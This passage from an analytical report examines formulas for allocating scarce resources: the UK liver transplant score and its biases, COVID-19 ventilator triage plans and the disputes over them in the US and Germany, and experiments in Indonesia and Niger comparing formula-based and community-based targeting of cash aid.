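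| 15 | 11.3 years | 12.6 years | Younger |
| No limit | 11.3 years | 22.6 years | Younger |

Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order, because both patients would still be alive when counting stopped. The order changes at a limit of about 13.6 years. With no limit, the younger patient ranks first as long as she lives at least 1.6 years longer after the transplant than the older one, so the result doesn't depend much on the invented lifespans. The estimate that she would live 2.4 years without a transplant is probably too low, since some younger patients would survive well beyond five. But even if the figure were eight years, she would gain 17 years from the transplant and still rank first.

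The Edinburgh researchers found that an older patient could score high enough to expect an offer while too healthy to meet the normal minimum for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to expect one. They also warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions of benefit inaccurate. One likely source of bias is that many people leave the list because they get a liver, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without it.

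NHS Blood and Transplant could have foreseen this. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group wrote through official channels that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group accepted the goal of maximising life years but complained that the formula would fail to meet it. It also argued, on grounds of fairness, that young people have not yet had the chance to live their lives. That argument would still apply if the formula counted every year correctly.

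### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The scheme's defenders have good evidence from its early years. Before the launch, the developers replayed past allocations using patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They compared deaths on the list and years lived when patients were ranked by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them. Ranking by the difference did best. Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients survived longer after joining it. Survival after transplants did not get worse.

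Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of non-urgent adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic explains some of the variation, since several centres closed for a time. Survival a year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

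It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the formula, because the 2018 reform replaced regional allocation with a national list at the same time. That change would have helped very sick patients in regions with few livers under almost any ranking. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saves more lives than the old one, but they suspect this is because of the national list, or because M1 measures need better than the earlier score did. If so, a national ranking by need might have saved about as many people and been easier to explain.

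The reform did help older patients, because death rates on the waiting list, which had differed by age, evened out under the new scheme. Removing the five-year limit would send some livers to younger people who could have survived a longer wait, and more older people would probably die waiting. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC in 2023 that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group".

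### When cancer raised predicted survival

Patients with liver cancer had a different problem, because the developers had built separate models for them using much less data. The cancer models were based on only 660 patients, who had joined the waiting list between 2009 and 2012, while the models for patients without cancer were based on 3,859.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested the models by adding a tumour to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculating the predictions. A small tumour typically multiplied predicted survival without a transplant by 2.08, and a large one by 1.49. Because the formula subtracts that survival, developing cancer made a patient less likely to get a liver. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, cancer patients rarely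 received livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A reader who commented on their essay defended the scheme, citing a published reply to the letter by Raj and colleagues. The reader wrote that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that early transplants can fail them because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but not predicting that the same person would live longer with a tumour than without one.

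The correction was slow. The committee monitoring the scheme raised concerns, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which sets the rules, agreed to review cancer patients' access. Statisticians re-estimated the models with data up to 2016. The working group found that the new scores agreed with clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for everyone else, so the statisticians revised the models again. The new estimates came into use in October 2022. Seven months later the agency also set the factor for whether the patient was in hospital to zero.

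David Eddy complained about Oregon that a formula is useless if people accept only the results they already agree with, and his complaint applies to this working group too. But clinical opinion was a sensible check here, because doctors knew that tumours don't prolong life and the error was hard to see from the model's individual coefficients.

### "She wouldn't understand"

Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, joined the liver transplant waiting list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. Two years later, aged 31, she was still waiting, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

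Meredith's story also appeared in a *Financial Times* investigation that November. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she found out by accident that a score would decide her place, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand, and she had no way to appeal. She eventually found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and colleagues, which showed her how much her age counted against her. Complexity was therefore a poor excuse for the secrecy, because a patient can see the effect of changing one variable without following all 28.

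This was a strong objection to the process, but Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, objected to the goal. He told the BBC that most of his younger patients were born with liver disease or developed it early, so they had not brought it on themselves through drinking or drugs. In his view, responsibility for an illness should affect who gets a liver. If the formula counted more years, most of his patients would benefit, but his objection would remain, because a 30-year-old whose liver disease came from drinking would gain just as much priority.

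Narayanan and colleagues argue more broadly that automation favours whatever is easy to calculate, and that survival is easier to calculate than what a patient deserves. No committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, so a prediction that looks neutral hides the question. Narayanan and colleagues don't reject maximising benefit, but they think a country should adopt it through democratic debate instead of drifting into it because the calculation is convenient. The reader who defended the scheme pointed out that the old ranking was also a statistical rule. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all formulas, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who chose the goal.

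The critics were more concerned with what the formula counted and the lack of any way to challenge it than with abolishing it. Few wanted to leave the whole choice to doctors.

### What the patient groups wanted

In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant held a formal review and asked patients for their views. Seven patient organisations replied together in April, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), and 103 people signed within a week. The organisations acknowledged that fewer people were dying on the list. Their main requests were:

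- independent peer review of the calculation, and publication in a form that patients could follow
- some weight for quality of life while waiting
- a review of how the formula treats age, with more credit for years beyond the fifth
- continued monitoring, with patients on the committee
- publication of what patients and the public had told the review.

They also wanted further discussion of the livers that centres still allocate locally.

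Patients gave testimony in support of the request about quality of life. One described three years on the waiting list, too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide in case life got any worse. Under a score based only on days alive, those years count as a success because the patient survived them. Worse, they count against the patient, because longer expected survival without a transplant lowers the score.

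Patients' request for this adjustment is striking because in Oregon disabled people's organisations opposed the plan, and quality-of-life scores contributed to the rejection of its first application. The adjustment can help or harm a patient depending on where it enters the formula. Suppose life on the waiting list has a health score of 0.4 and life after a transplant 0.8. Using the Edinburgh medians, an older patient gains 1,599 × 0.8 − 263 × 0.4 = 1,174 quality-adjusted days and a younger one 1,573 × 0.8 − 861 × 0.4 = 914. The adjustment reduces the older patient's advantage from 88% to 28%. If the younger patient is so ill that waiting scores only 0.1, the two gains are almost equal.

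But if the younger patient also has a disability that a new liver won't cure, and would score 0.6 after the transplant, the gain falls from 914 to 599. The American health department was worried about this kind of discrimination. A scheme could avoid it by giving priority to patients with poor quality of life before the transplant and ignoring their quality of life afterwards.

### The review turns back towards need

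The draft recommendations, which NHS Blood and Transplant presented in webinars in September 2025, went roughly in that direction. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response dated 29 September, describes them in some detail. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, for which a transplant is the only life-saving treatment.

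The review proposed a score based on need that included quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death. It advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points, and patients who disagreed with their priority could appeal. A public calculator would let people work out their own scores. The committee also wanted a simpler design that the agency could change quickly, after finding that some fixes the agency's advisers had agreed on had still not been made more than five years later.

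If NHS Blood and Transplant follows this advice, it will give up the principle that made the scheme unusual, that a liver should go where it does most good. The draft does not reject that principle, but benefit is hard to predict and the complicated score had created suspicion. PSC Support, a patient group, backed the change on condition that the new score made up for what a measure of need alone would miss. The group still trusted doctors more than the score in at least one respect. It asked that centres keep control of their local livers for now, because doctors had used that discretion to help patients whom the national formula left waiting.

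Derek Manas, the agency's medical director for transplantation, announced at the end of 2025 that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). Mumford heads the agency's transplant statistics, and Rowe is apparently the liver specialist who co-wrote the letter about implausible cancer scores. Putting a critic in joint charge is promising. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (November 2025) says staff were still working out what effect the recommendations would have. Manas gave no starting date, and no replacement score appears to be in use a year later.

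The agency has gone further in changing how it allocates hearts. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from donors aged 16 or over, starting the following week. They had ranked behind adults for these hearts and waited five times as long. Doctors and families had campaigned for the change, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). People could easily see that the heart rule put children behind adults, whereas it took measurements by outside researchers to show that the liver formula favoured older patients.

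### What people say who are not waiting

Members of the public seem more comfortable with an algorithm than the patients it ranks are. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 people in the UK through an online panel, and 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried that it would dehumanise care and miss important nuances. They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy or the ability to explain its decisions, whereas Meredith most wanted an explanation. People who are not on a waiting list may care most about whether its ranking is accurate on average, but a patient on it needs to know whether their own place is right.

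The survey is a pilot, and its participants were not a random sample of the country. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The results also do not settle what the AI should maximise. Participants wanted it to consider urgency, the chance of survival, life years gained, age, quality of life, and past and future drinking. Most did not want it to consider gender, social disadvantage, criminal records or contribution to society. Participants were split on whether to train it on past decisions or give it explicit objectives.

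Some of those factors involve predicting how patients will behave. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) also reports on 172 UK adults, each of whom judged one of two versions of a case. When a patient was likely to reject the liver for immunological reasons, 91.9% accepted giving that patient lower priority. When the likely cause was a failure to take medication, 69.8% did. An allocator that maximises benefit would treat the two patients identically, because the expected loss is the same, and the authors argue that it should. Responsibility would seem to count against the patient who skips medication, but participants unwilling to lower that patient's priority may have thought it unfair to penalise people for something they had not yet done.

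American evidence also complicates the British turn towards need. In *Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation*, O'Dell and colleagues (2019) used conjoint analysis, inferring how much each feature matters to people from their choices between options that differ in several ways. They found little support for allocating livers solely by the risk of dying on the waiting list, and strong support for getting the best results after transplants. Respondents also wanted to consider cost, keep organs local and favour American citizens or residents. The researchers proposed a way to build such preferences into the national score. A formula that did so would match public opinion better but save fewer lives, since a liver kept nearby may not go to the person who would gain most from it.

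Public opinion directly affects the number of livers available. In the 2023 survey, 72.7% of participants said that using AI would not make them less likely to donate their organs, but more than a quarter did not say this. If a formula obtained 5% more life from each liver but put off more than about 4.8% of donors, it would save less life in total than the ranking it replaced. Nothing suggests that the liver score has had this effect, but there are few donors to spare. In September 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant put organ donation on an urgent footing for the first time, after a sharp fall in the number of donors, according to Independent Living's *Organ donation* (2026).

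## Intensive care triage in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in the United States and Europe feared that they would run out of ventilators. If they had, intensive care doctors would have had to choose within hours between people they had only just met. Many American states had, or quickly wrote, crisis plans that ranked patients by a score. Most of the plans aimed to save as many lives as possible. This is the simplest expected-value goal, since each patient counts as one life multiplied by their chance of survival.

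The plans counted only survival with treatment, whereas the liver score subtracts survival without it. This matters little here, because someone who needs a ventilator will usually die without one.

### How the plans ranked patients

Most plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors give a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six things: oxygen in the blood, blood pressure, platelets, kidney function, liver function and consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a higher risk of death.

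*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found detailed public guidelines in only 26 states. Fifteen used the SOFA organ-failure score and three used a modified version. Eleven excluded some patients before scoring, such as people with severe dementia or cancer that had spread. To break ties, six plans favoured younger patients, five considered order of arrival, and two favoured health workers and other key staff. Thirteen states reported involving the community, but none mentioned testing whether its ranking worked.

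The University of Pittsburgh wrote one of the most widely copied plans. The March version, *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* (2020), called counting survivors alone a "thin conception" of doing the greatest good, so the plan also aimed to save years of life. The university's April version (2020) gave patients between 1 and 8 points, and those with the fewest had priority. Up to four points came from SOFA, a measure of organ failure. Patients got two more if another illness would probably kill them within five years, or four more if within one year. Ties went to younger people and front-line health workers, and the plan treated doctors and hospital cleaners alike, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UPMC develops 8-point system to allocate scarce ventilators*.

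### One ventilator and three patients

Saving the most lives and saving the most years of life can require different choices. Suppose three patients need the last ventilator. Their chances of survival and life expectancies are invented, but the last two columns apply the real rules of New York and Pittsburgh.

| Patient | SOFA | Chance of survival | Years left if they survive | Expected life years | New York tier | Pittsburgh points |
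|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, with a fatal lung disease | 3 | 85% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Aged 70, otherwise healthy | 5 | 80% | 12 | 9.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 35, otherwise healthy | 8 | 65% | 45 | 29.3 | 2 | 2 |

An allocator that maximises lives picks the 60-year-old, and one that maximises life years picks the 35-year-old. In New York, a lottery would decide between the first two, since both are in the top tier. Pittsburgh's plan would favour the 70-year-old, because it factored in remaining years only when a patient had very few.

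If 100 ventilators went to patients like the 60-year-old, 85 would survive and live 68 more years in total. If they went to patients like the 35-year-old, 65 would survive and live 2,925 more years in total. Maximizing life years would therefore mean accepting 20 more deaths.

Disagreements of this kind also arose between real plans. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same patients' records and reports that one put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest tier and the other 8.9%, and that they selected substantially different people.

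### Whom the public would save

*Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Grover and colleagues in which 515 people ranked eight principles for allocating scarce treatment. "Saving the most lives" and "sickest first" had the most support, and lotteries had the least. But the sickest patients often have the worst chance of survival, so a hospital could seldom follow both of the most popular principles.

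*Who Gets the Last Bed?* asked members of the public to choose between patients for a single intensive care bed, and compared their choices with guidance for Australia and New Zealand. About two thirds favoured patients who were more likely to survive, but they also favoured those who were younger, had been healthier before catching COVID-19 or were caring for someone. The other third chose more or less at random, which could mean that they objected to ranking patients or just found the questions hard. About 40% of the whole sample gave priority to front-line health workers.

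The preference for the young does not depend on their having a better chance of survival. In *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, respondents divided ventilators among equally ill patients in different age groups. An equal split would have given each group ten, but on average respondents gave more to patients under 40 and fewer to those aged 60 or over.

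Thomas and colleagues ran an experiment on lotteries with 15,380 people in 14 countries. In the scenario, a clinic had 500 doses of vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half the respondents judged a plan to draw names at random, and the other half judged a plan for independent doctors to pick the nurses who would benefit most. Average agreement, out of 100, was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors' plan. The doctors' plan scored higher in every country, although average agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. This is indirect evidence about triage by score, since nobody's life was immediately at stake and some respondents may have supported the doctors' plan more because they trusted doctors than because they wanted to maximise benefit.

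An earlier study of Dutch students, which Thomas and colleagues also describe, suggests that people dislike lotteries even when they see no better way to choose. When two patients needed the same hospital bed, most of the students thought them equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin.

Average responses can also hide deep disagreement. Awad and colleagues surveyed representative samples totalling 4,000 people in four countries, according to the same review. Large groups wanted extensive triage, while others just as opposed to it preferred a random draw or first come, first served. A hospital that maximised lives saved could therefore have majority support and still face many people who rejected ranking patients at all.

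### How well SOFA predicted survival

A plan to save the most lives is only as good as its predictions. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked SOFA against the records of 95,549 Black and white patients in American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. With the tiers from the Pennsylvania plan, the share of stays that ended in death was as follows:

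| SOFA score | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 (highest priority) | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–8 | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more (lowest priority) | 50.1% | 47.7% |

In the top tier, Black patients were less likely to die than white patients, so the score had overestimated Black patients' risk. A hospital could easily have missed this, because almost the same proportion of each group reached that tier. One possible cause is that SOFA uses blood creatinine to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well.

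Miller and colleagues calculated that in a severe shortage the Pennsylvania tiers could have wrongly denied priority to Black patients in up to 15.6% of their stays. That figure may be too high. The researchers raised the cutoff for Black patients by two points, which made average death rates equal among everyone eligible for a ventilator. But patients near a cutoff are sicker than average, so the Black patients added by this change may not have been likelier to survive than the white patients they would have displaced.

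*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites another study that found this bias. Among 166,751 intensive care patients, SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths for Black and Hispanic patients. Both that study and Miller's used patients from before the pandemic. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that at the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System in 2020, Black patients with COVID-19 were more likely than white patients to have a SOFA score of at least 6. Patients with scores that high would have lost top priority under the Pennsylvania tiers. The difference in scores could be partly because the Black patients were sicker.

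SOFA also predicted COVID-19 survival poorly. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that age alone was a better predictor among 2,648 patients in the northeastern United States. In random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died was older about 80% of the time.

*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* estimated how New York's plan would have affected 674 patients on ventilators during the first surge. Nearly a quarter of them would have been denied a ventilator or had theirs withdrawn. Of these patients, 44.4% would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 34.8% of the newly arrived patients who received a reallocated one. The plan did not widen existing health disparities, but it might have led to more deaths, even though it was meant to save lives.

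### American disability complaints

Disabled people's organisations began to challenge the plans before hospitals had to use them. Some of Alabama's websites still carried a 2010 document that allegedly let hospitals refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". Two organisations complained to the federal health department (HHS), which had refused Oregon's list in 1992. On 28 March 2020 its civil rights office warned hospitals not to discriminate against disabled or older people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. Alabama disowned the document within days. It also promised not to use strict age cutoffs in future, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020).

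Pennsylvania's plan, the subject of a complaint on 3 April, was closer to allocation by expected value than Alabama's document because it scored patients instead of excluding them outright. The plan listed disabilities that would lower a patient's priority, and the complainants alleged that it did this without an assessment of how the disability affected that patient. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that the state removed these automatic penalties within two weeks. The state also required an individual assessment based on medical evidence and ruled out judgements about quality of life.

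The Alabama and Pennsylvania complaints were two of nearly a dozen from a national coalition, which also settled one against Tennessee in June, according to the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020). The department closed both cases without finding either state liable, so they are better evidence of what states would give up under pressure than of what the law required.

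The department did not object to ranking patients by their chance of survival. Roger Severino, who ran the civil rights office, encouraged states to adopt clear triage policies within the law. But when the University of Pittsburgh (2021) revised its plan in June 2021, it changed the plan's goals as well as its inputs. The two stated goals were now to save as many lives as possible and to give people equitable access to care. The plan no longer listed saving life years as a goal, though that goal had been meant to make the plan less "thin".

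### Germany's two rulings

German doctors had no triage law, only guidelines from their professional associations. These gave priority to patients who were more likely to survive treatment, and counted frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of a poor chance of survival. Nine people brought a constitutional complaint because they feared that doctors would mistake a disability for one of these signs and leave them to die. In December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the complaints of eight of them and ordered the legislature to protect disabled people (*Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*, 2021).

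The court accepted that doctors may choose the patient who is more likely to survive the acute illness, because this involves no judgement about the worth of a life. It did not accept choosing by long-term life expectancy, which would regularly put disabled people last. Britain's liver score, which uses a five-year horizon, would be hard to reconcile with this distinction. The court also warned about the frailty scale in the guidelines. Many disabled people need help with daily tasks, and doctors could easily mistake this for frailty even when it did not affect their chance of survival.

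Parliament passed a law a year later. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. They could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone, and two experienced doctors normally had to agree. The law also banned taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

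A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German website on constitutional law, argued that this ban made the other rules practically irrelevant. Patients rarely arrive all at once. If someone with a 20% chance of survival takes the last bed in the morning, a patient with a 90% chance who arrives at noon must go without. The law required doctors to allocate beds by chance of survival, but in many cases the beds would have gone to whoever arrived first.

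Fourteen doctors challenged the law with their union's support, and the court declared it void in a decision published in November 2025. The court found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the power to regulate triage in this way belonged to the states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the triage rules were acceptable, and its 2021 ruling still stands, so disabled people remain entitled to protection.

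The medical chamber in Bremen (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatment is highly important", 2025). Two days later, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen) called on the states to agree on uniform rules quickly. Even with no machine involved, the two sides disagreed about who should decide, because the doctors did not want parliament to control their choices and disabled people did not want to depend on the doctors' judgement.

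### Objections that better predictions would not remove

The goal of saving the most lives fared better in these disputes than the goal of saving the most life years. Officials and judges in both countries accepted the chance of survival as a reason to choose one patient over another, but they rejected some of the information that triage plans had used to estimate it.

Some of that information was poor evidence. A diagnosis of intellectual disability is a bad substitute for examining the patient, and better predictions could satisfy both the complainants and anyone who wants to save more lives. Age is a harder case because it did help to predict deaths from COVID-19. Germany's law excluded it anyway, which probably meant that fewer lives would be saved. The court's objection to using life expectancy would still apply even with better data, since it covered people whose disability "actually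 or purportedly" shortens their lives.

Public opinion does not resolve this conflict. Respondents in the surveys wanted to favour younger patients and people who had been healthier before they fell ill. An allocator that followed these preferences would do much of what the German complainants had feared, and its defenders could cite majority support. Disabled people have more to lose from such a rule than most respondents, but they are a minority in any representative survey.

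Some of their organisations also reject the goal. The German Disability Council's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026) asked the states for written records of every decision and for advocates in hospitals to represent disabled patients. It also wanted doctors to stop comparing the odds once they had established that several patients had a real chance of surviving. If one patient's chance is 90% and another's is 20%, choosing between them at random saves 0.55 lives on average, compared with 0.9 if the first patient always gets the bed. The council considers any comparison of patients' odds especially likely to lead to discrimination, so a more accurate score would not be enough to win its support.

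## Formulas against village meetings in Indonesia and Niger

Experiments in Indonesia and Niger offer better evidence than triage disputes of how people would react to a different rule, because the disputes show only how people react to the rule they face. In both countries, researchers working with the government randomly assigned villages to different ways of choosing who would get cash, then asked residents what they thought of the result.

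The cash was for poor households, which are hard to identify where most people work informally and have no payslips. An office that can't check incomes can either use a formula to predict who is poor or ask the neighbours.

### How a proxy means test works

A *proxy means test* is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits a visitor can see or easily check. A government builds and uses one in four steps:

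1. It surveys a sample of households in detail, recording what they consume along with simple traits such as the type of roof, the number of children and whether they own a motorbike.
2. It uses regression to find the weight on each trait that best predicts consumption per person.
3. It sends staff to every household to record the traits, and calculates a score.
4. It pays the households with the lowest scores, down to a cut-off.

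An invented formula with four traits, in thousands of rupiah per person per month, shows how this can go wrong:

**predicted consumption = 250 + 60 × concrete floor + 120 × motorbike + 80 × refrigerator − 25 × number of children**

A family with a concrete floor, a motorbike and two children scores 250 + 60 + 120 − 50 = 380. If the cut-off is 320, it gets no aid. Suppose the main earner fell ill last month and the family now lives on 200. Its score is still 380, so it will qualify only if it sells the motorbike.

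Real formulas use many more traits but are still imprecise. The Indonesian formula used 49 traits and explained 48% of the variation in consumption on average. If predicted and actual consumption both roughly follow bell curves, a program that uses a formula this accurate to pay the 30% of households with the lowest predicted consumption will miss about 37% of the poorest 30%. A proxy means test, like Togo's phone-data model and Jordan's ranking of poor households, predicts poverty, not how much good the money would do.

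### A string from wall to wall

The main alternative is *community targeting*, in which residents decide which of their neighbours are poorest. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared the two methods in 640 Indonesian communities with an average of 54 households each. The government's national cash programme, which chose recipients by combining lists from neighbourhood leaders with a formula, had missed 47% of the poor in 2005–2006, according to the World Bank. When the programme returned in 2008, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests over who was on the lists.

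In 209 communities, government staff surveyed every household and a computer applied the formula. In another 214, residents met to rank the households. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best off, and held up each household's name card in random order. Residents compared each household with those already on the string until they agreed where its card belonged. Meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average. Nobody at the meetings knew how many households would be paid, but the facilitator promised the government would not change the ranking.

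The other 217 communities used a hybrid. Residents ranked everyone, but the facilitator told them at the start that officials would check the lowest-ranked households. Officials then used the formula to choose recipients from those households. In all three groups, each selected household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage for a labourer.

The researchers had already surveyed consumption, so they could compare each list with a poverty line of about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. In this table, the figures for the ranking and the hybrid are the formula's average plus each method's estimated effect.

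| | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or wrongly left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Non-poor households that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households left out (exclusion error) | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per community | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the community's head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
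| Heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

The formula was slightly more accurate than the community ranking. Its overall error rate was three points lower, but the difference is only marginally significant, and most of it comes from households near the poverty line. In a simulation with monthly payments of about $10, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5%, and the community ranking cut it to 32.0%. The ranking cost $65 per village to run, while the formula cost $146.

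Residents preferred the community ranking to the formula. They made over 60% fewer complaints about it, and in Central Java, where the researchers also interviewed households after the payments, people wanted fewer changes to the list. With the formula, 57% could name a poor household that should have been added, compared with 38% with the community ranking.

### Widows, large families and smokers

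Alatas and colleagues found that residents' rankings of each other contained information about consumption that the formula's traits had missed. Residents also had most of the formula's information but weighted it differently, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their extra errors.

Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers at the meetings ranked those headed by widows about 11 percentile points poorer than others, while the formula ranked the two groups almost the same. The villagers ranked larger families as better off than their consumption per person suggested, perhaps because people who live together share costs. They also ranked people with relatives among the local leaders as better off, possibly because such people could expect help in a crisis. They did not penalise households that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol. They seem to have regarded drinking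 as one more problem for the family, whereas Nigel Heaton, the British liver surgeon, thought it should count against a patient.

This idea of poverty was widely shared. Holding meetings in the daytime, when more women came, made no difference to the results. Before the experiment, the researchers asked residents privately to rank some of their neighbours and to rate their own poverty. Community rankings correlated at 0.75 with these private rankings, against 0.51 for the formula. They also matched residents' ratings of their own poverty more closely, at 0.45 against 0.34.

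The formula's lower error rate therefore depends on defining poverty as low consumption per person. Many Indonesian complaints may have been objections to that definition, from people who thought a widow should get aid before a large family with the same consumption per person.

### Niger's three committees

Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment in 318 villages in Niger, with much more money at stake. Selected households received about $17 a month for two years. About 85% of households in the area were poor, but the programme could pay only around 40% of households, so even perfect targeting would have left out roughly half of the poor.

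One group of villages used a proxy means test for low consumption. A second used a formula designed to predict which households would run short of food in the lean season before the harvest. In the third, each village chose three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and a mixed group of other residents. Each committee ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the rankings.

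As in Indonesia, the proxy means test was best at finding households with low consumption. Of the households it selected, 93% were poor, compared with 85% of those the committees selected. But 85% of the households the committees rejected were poor too, so by this measure the committees did no better than random selection.

Premand and Schnitzer also reported the views of people who received nothing. Three to five months after payments began, these residents answered as follows:

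| Residents who received nothing | Committees | Proxy means test | Food-insecurity formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the same method used again | 65% | 75% | 79% |
| Said a non-poor household had been selected | 31% | 47% | 41% |
| Said a poor household had been left out | 80% | 76% | 84% |

They were more willing to see a formula used again, even though they were more likely to say it had paid somebody who wasn't poor. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. Among people who did get the money, about 95% wanted the same method used again, whichever it was.

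The Nigerien preference for formulas is weaker than the Indonesian preference for meetings. When asked directly, residents who received nothing were about as satisfied with the committees as with the proxy means test. Across all residents, the proxy means test led by only four points on whether the method should be used again, a gap that could be due to chance. Approval at village assemblies was even less informative. Premand and Schnitzer report in their 2018 working paper of the same title that the assemblies approved over 99% of the selected households, but that people seemed reluctant to challenge a list once officials had presented it.

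In both experiments, the formula was somewhat better at identifying households with low consumption, but residents saw fewer undeserving households on the list their neighbours had made. The experiments differ on which method people preferred and on whether the formula matched local ideas of poverty. In Niger, the formula matched those ideas about as well as the committees did. Neighbours considered 59% of the households it selected very poor, compared with 62% of those the committees selected.

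### Accuracy, voice or trust?

Accuracy does not explain which methods people preferred. Indonesians preferred the method that was worse at finding households with low consumption. In Niger, people most wanted to repeat the food-insecurity formula, although it was worse than the proxy means test at finding households with low consumption and worse than the other two methods at finding households that neighbours considered very poor.

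Having a personal say doesn't explain much of the satisfaction either. In half of the Indonesian communities that held meetings, the local head chose who could attend, up to seven people. About 18% of households there reported going to a meeting, compared with 48% where everyone was invited, but satisfaction was the same. Satisfaction was also no higher where the ranking happened to resemble the formula's. Alatas and colleagues infer that people valued knowing that someone local had decided, though they accept that the list itself may have mattered too.

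Under the hybrid, residents went through the same ranking process, but the formula could overrule them. Compared with the formula alone, village heads liked the hybrid better and there were fewer complaints, but households were no more satisfied. This suggests that households are more satisfied only when the local decision is final. An agency that consults people and then lets an algorithm decide may get a similar response.

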